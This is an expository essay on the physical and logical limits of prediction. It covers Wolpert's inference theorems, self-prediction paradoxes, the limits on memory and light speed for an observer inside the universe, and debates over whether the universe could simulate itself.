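A quantum computer with 400 good logical qubits could run the same circuit directly, with one operation for each gate. This kind of simulation may already be useful. Physicists study materials with the Fermi-Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between points on a grid. Aaronson reports that quantum computers now apparently give the best available estimates of some properties of the model's two-dimensional version.

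Each run of such a machine gives only one string of results. By repeating the run 10,000 times, an observer can estimate the probability that a particular qubit will be 1 to within about one percentage point. But a whole 400-bit string from a random circuit typically has a probability of around one in 10^120. A machine that had made a billion runs a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have produced the same string twice, so an observer could not estimate that probability by counting results.

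The machine also could not predict which string a second, identical machine would produce next. Ordinary quantum theory gives only the probabilities. In Palmer's theory, the order of the bits in each string determines the result. That order represents the qubits' relationship to the rest of the universe, but it is hidden from the observer.

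## A computer that tries to predict the universe it belongs to

Someone asks a computer that can print only "yes" or "no" whether its next output will be "no". If it prints "yes", it is wrong because its output was not "no", and if it prints "no", it is wrong because its output was "no". More speed or memory would not help it answer correctly.

Let Y be +1 if the output is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". A correct answer is "yes" exactly when the output is "no", so Y = −Y, which neither value satisfies. Like the contrary voter's choice, the output may still be completely determined, and an engineer who has read the program could predict it.

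### What no device can infer

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved theorems about this puzzle that apply to any predictor that is part of the universe. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) starts from the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. In each history, a device has a setting and then gives a yes-or-no answer. The setting covers everything the user does to prepare the device, including the program, the data and the question. The device infers a variable, such as the weather at noon, if for every possible value there is a setting with which it correctly answers "will it have this value?" in every allowed history that contains that setting.

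This definition is lenient, since a device counts as inferring something even if it reaches the right answer by accident. Even so, no device infers everything, because no device infers its own answer. To do that, it would need one setting that correctly answers "will the answer be yes?", which is easy, and another that correctly answers "will the answer be no?", which is impossible because it would require Y = −Y.

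In a deterministic universe, the problem remains even if nobody asks the computer about itself, because the question can be rephrased. Suppose the computer answers at 11 o'clock, and let H be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if its display showed "yes" at 11. Suppose we ask the computer beforehand whether the universe will be outside H at noon. The question mentions only the state of the universe at noon, but the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the display showed "no". Wolpert points out that even programming the computer with the correct answer would not help.

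H is an unusual thing to ask about, though, because whether the universe is in H can depend on the exact state of every particle that light from the display has touched. Weather forecasters don't need to know anything that detailed.

Two separate computers can run into the same contradiction. For example, Alice's computer has to predict whether Bob's will answer "yes", and Bob's has to predict whether Alice's will answer "no". Alice's is right only if the two answers are the same, and Bob's is right only if they are different, so one of them must be wrong, even if the computers never exchange a signal.

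A universe with only four possible worlds is enough to show how this works. The table adapts an example that Wolpert gives with a grid of particles:

| World | Alice's setting | Bob's setting | Alice's answer | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | R | yes | yes |
| 2 | P | S | no | no |
| 3 | Q | R | no | yes |
| 4 | Q | S | yes | no |

With setting P, Alice's computer always gives the same answer as Bob's, so it correctly answers "will Bob's computer answer yes?" With setting Q, it always gives the opposite answer, so it correctly answers "will Bob's computer answer no?" Alice's computer therefore infers Bob's.

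Bob's computer can't do the same. With setting R, its answer matches Alice's in world 1 but not in world 3, and with setting S, it matches in world 2 but not in world 4. Whichever question Bob asks about Alice's computer, his computer is right in half the worlds, which is no better than chance.

Changing the entries can reverse the roles, but it can't make both computers succeed. Alice would need a setting that always makes the answers equal, and Bob would need one that always makes them different. Some world contains both settings, and the answers there can't be both equal and different.

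This argument assumes that every setting of one device can occur together with every setting of the other. Wolpert calls such devices distinguishable. In any group of devices where every pair is distinguishable, at most one can infer all the others. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* adds that if one device infers another, and their answers are not copies or opposites of each other, there are at least three different yes-or-no variables that the inferred device cannot infer.

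Wolpert also defined a stronger ability, in which one device can reproduce the answer a second device would give at any of the second device's settings. No two devices can do this to each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. A universe can therefore contain at most one device that reproduces all the others and infers every variable under consideration. Such a device would need infinitely many settings, and it could have this ability only for a moment, because the same device a minute later counts as a second device.

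### What the theorems assume

Wolpert published an earlier version in 2000, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I*, which applies the argument to a single computer. A computer that could predict anything about any outside system from data about that system would have to be able to predict another computer of the same design. But at least one of the two must fail to predict the other, and if they are equally well placed, neither can be sure of succeeding. So if the universe could contain two copies of a computer, that computer cannot correctly predict everything about every system in advance.

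The same paper proves by counting that some questions can't be put to a computer. If a computer can give 10 different outputs, there are 2^10 = 1,024 yes-or-no questions about which one it will give. A second computer needs at least 1,024 possible outputs to take all these questions, because Wolpert requires each output to include the question it answers. The first computer would then need at least 2^1024 outputs to take every question about the second, but it has only 10. The argument works for any number of outputs the first computer starts with.

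None of these proofs relies on infinity, chaos or quantum theory. The four-world universe is finite, nothing in it is chaotic, and every fact about it is definite. The theorems would also hold for a computer that could solve the halting problem. They apply to observation, memory and control as well as prediction, because the definition of inference doesn't say whether the answer comes before or after the event. So no device can reliably recall everything about the past, just as none can predict the whole future.

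The theorems assume that the device always answers "yes" or "no". A computer that may print "don't know" can avoid being wrong. The theorems also concern only devices guaranteed to be right in every history that contains the setting, so they don't rule out a computer that is nearly always right. Finally, they assume that the users can choose their settings independently. If a wire between the two computers blocked the contradictory combinations of settings, each computer could infer the other.

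### People who hear the prediction

The philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist Donald MacKay had made similar arguments without the mathematics. In 1950 Popper suggested that paradoxes like Gödel's can prevent a system from predicting its own behaviour. In 1960 MacKay considered a person who hears a prediction of what he will do. Suppose a scientist calculates from the state of a man's brain that he will order tea. If the man hears this and believes it, his brain is no longer in the state the scientist used. The scientist could instead look for a prediction that would come true if the man believed it, but it might be false if he didn't. MacKay concluded that no prediction exists that the man would be right to believe and wrong to reject. He took this to mean that the choice is free in one sense, even if the brain is a machine.

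A prediction can be correct even if the people it concerns hear it. Suppose that if a radio station forecasts N cars on the ring road, 3,000 − N/2 cars turn up. A forecast of 2,000 is then correct even though every driver has heard it. Wolpert points out that control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, routinely allows for the effect of a prediction on the system. A correct forecast is impossible only if every possible forecast would cause a reaction that makes it wrong, as with the contrary voter.

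In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) asks how much work it takes to foresee a decision. He treats a person, a dog or a phone as a program that answers yes-or-no questions, and counts no answer within a fixed number of steps as "no". The argument that rules out a fast predictor for every program also applies to these deciders, so any general method of predicting them must sometimes take more steps than the decider itself. Lloyd concludes that simulating yourself to foresee your own choice is less efficient than simply making it.

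Lloyd goes further and claims that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must, on average, do at least as much computing as we do. His proof doesn't support this, because it shows only that every general method is slow for some deciders. Others can be easier to predict, as his own example shows. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order.

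The theorem also counts steps rather than seconds, so a fast computer can take more steps than a brain and still finish first. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain and announces the decision before the person has made it. The theorem still limits self-prediction, which he thinks explains why decisions feel free. He proposes a test in which a decider asks whether it reasons step by step, whether it can model its own behaviour, and whether it can predict its own decisions. A decider that answers yes to the first two questions and no to the third will probably believe it has free will. A thermostat fails the test because it can't model anything, but Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system could pass.

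### A part cannot hold the whole

Size limits an internal observer in a simpler way. A memory of M bits has 2^M states, so it can't have a different state for each of the 2^N states of a larger system of N bits. Suppose the universe stores 10^90 bits and someone turns a tenth of it into a computer. The computer has 2^(10^89) states, and the rest of the universe has 2^(9 × 10^89). Each state of the computer would have to represent, on average, 2^(8 × 10^89) states of the rest of the universe.

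A part can still hold a compressed description of the whole if the whole has enough regularity. A memory containing a billion 0s takes one line to describe. But most states have no such regularity. Fewer than 2^(N−10) descriptions are more than ten bits shorter than N bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 N-bit states can be compressed by that much.

The universe might have a short complete description, since its laws seem simple and its early state was very uniform. If both fit on a page and nothing happened by chance, that page would determine everything that happens. But someone who wanted to know tomorrow's weather would have to calculate it from the early state, unless there was a shortcut, and would also have to locate Earth in the result. If quantum measurements are truly random, the page would not be enough, because each outcome would add information that the laws and the early state don't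 contain.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the size limit to machines that learn. It describes a learning program as a finite pattern inside an endless world, such as the grid of the Game of Life, where the world's rules run the program. The world has more capacity than the program, however large the program is. A program that stops learning does worse than one that keeps adapting, by the paper's proposed measure of success.

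Even a computer with enough memory could not collect its data in time. To predict at noon today exactly what will happen in a room at noon tomorrow, it would need to know the state of everything within 24 light hours, because anything in that region could affect the room by then. Data from the edge of the region travel no faster than light, so they would arrive no earlier than the effects they were needed to predict. For the same reason, nobody can know today that a flash from an exploding star will arrive tomorrow.

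Coarse predictions avoid most of these problems. NASA's catalogue lists solar eclipses as far ahead as the year 3000, although the Earth's uneven rotation makes it uncertain where people will see the distant ones. The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, but a few dozen numbers describing the Sun, the Moon and the planets are enough to calculate when eclipses will happen. This works because the Earth's average motion depends on the average motions of a few other bodies and hardly at all on its individual atoms. Forecasts also don't affect eclipses. Share prices are harder to predict because they depend on details of what many people think, and they change when people hear a prediction.

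### Simulating the universe from inside

By Lloyd's estimate, a complete, direct simulation of the universe would take all of its matter. A computer built from a billionth of that matter would be a billion times slower than the universe and would run out of memory at the start.

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, tests the idea that our universe is itself a simulation by working out what it would cost to run one. He uses the Bekenstein bound to estimate the information inside the particle horizon and charges kT ln 2 of energy for each bit, at the temperature of the cosmic microwave background. His results, with the energies in joules, are:

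| What the computer simulates | Bits | Energy for one step |
|---|---|---|
| The observable universe, to the Planck length | 3.5 × 10^124 | 9 × 10^101 |
| The Earth, to the Planck length | 10^75 | 3 × 10^52 |
| The Earth, to about 10^-23 metres | 1.7 × 10^51 | 4 × 10^28 |

He estimates that the observable universe contains about 3 × 10^71 joules, which he concludes is too little to begin simulating another universe like it. One step of the detailed Earth simulation would use the rest energy of a cluster of several hundred thousand stars. The coarse version is just fine enough to reproduce the most energetic neutrinos detected passing through the planet. Each step of this version would use about two minutes of the Sun's output, but the simulation would need an enormous number of steps.

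These energy figures are much weaker than they look, because kT ln 2 is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, not to store one. Vazza acknowledges that reversible computing is possible but argues that AND and error correction require erasure. The Toffoli gate computes AND without erasure, so error correction is the real obstacle. His estimate for the observable universe is also about ten times the holographic bound for the same sphere, because Bekenstein's formula applies only where gravity is weak.

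His estimate for the detailed Earth is the maximum information that a region of its size and energy could hold. The real planet holds far less, about 10^51 bits at roughly ten bits per atom.

Memory is a separate obstacle. Storing a complete copy of the universe in an arbitrary state takes as many bits as the universe has, so a computer that is only part of the universe can't hold one.

Critics say Vazza refuted a claim nobody had made. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on his paper in the same journal, and *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a post on the blog simulism, objects that showing a universe like ours can't simulate a similar one doesn't refute the original argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that argument in 2003, and it requires only simulated people and surroundings detailed enough to convince them. Bostrom estimated that simulating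 all human thought so far would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, a tiny fraction of what the universe could perform. Vazza accepts that a universe with very different physics could simulate ours. But a simulation that only has to convince its inhabitants can differ from the real world, so it wouldn't predict what will happen here.

### A copy that falls behind

A computer that simulates its own universe must also simulate itself, including the simulation it is running, which contains another copy of the computer, and so on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) concludes from this that no computer can simulate the universe it is in, although one outside that universe could.

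Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, shows that this regress is not a logical obstacle. He assumes the physical Church-Turing thesis, that a computer program could reproduce any physical process. He then uses a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s, by which a program can work with a complete copy of its own text. The trick resembles this instruction:

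Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can make anyone who follows it write out the whole instruction again without containing an endless series of copies. Wolpert concludes from results of this kind that we might be living in a simulation that we ourselves are running. Mapping Ignorance's *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (2026) explains that it also follows that if some universe can simulate ours accurately, ours could simulate that one in return. The Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* adds that this raises the possibility of closed loops of universes simulating one another.

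The copies don't go on endlessly if each one runs behind the last. Suppose a computer simulates its universe at a thousandth of real speed, starting from the moment it was switched on. After 1,000 years, it has simulated the first year. In that simulation, the simulated computer has run for a year and simulated about nine hours, the computer inside its simulation has simulated about 30 seconds, and the copies a little further in have barely started.

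This doesn't help with prediction, because the simulation is always behind the events it describes. If it ran ahead, the computer could read its own next output and print the opposite, which would make the simulation wrong.

Wolpert's theorems of 2000 and 2007 are consistent with this result, because a simulator only has to reproduce its own output, which amounts to answering "yes" to "will your answer be yes?" It never has to print the opposite of what it prints. However, Kleene's theorem assumes unlimited memory. In a finite universe, the simulated state has to fit into part of the real one, so the simulation could work only if the state could be compressed, for example because most of the universe's memory was still blank at the simulated moment.

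### How much stays unpredictable

Keeping a prediction secret helps when predicting the contrary voter or MacKay's tea drinker. It doesn't help a computer predict its own output, because the prediction is that output. Nor does it let both Alice's computer and Bob's predict correctly, because the limit on them doesn't depend on either seeing the other's answer.

Restricting the questions works much better. Wolpert proved that for any single variable there is, at least on paper, a device that infers it. He also concedes that his limits often don't matter, because people want answers to particular questions. His theorems don't rule out a computer that predicts every eclipse correctly.

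Predicting only separate systems is a less reliable way to avoid the problem, because another computer is also a separate system. But the theorem about two computers applies only when each tries to infer the other. The Moon does not predict an astronomer's computer, and the astronomer can ask questions about the Moon that do not depend on the computer's answer.

The contradiction need not force many errors. Suppose the users of the two computers choose at random, and independently, between asking whether the other computer will answer "yes" and whether it will answer "no". In half the rounds they choose different questions, and exactly one computer must be wrong. Alice's computer could always be right while Bob's is wrong half the time, or each could be wrong a quarter of the time. The contradiction forces no errors if the users ask about something else, such as the weather.
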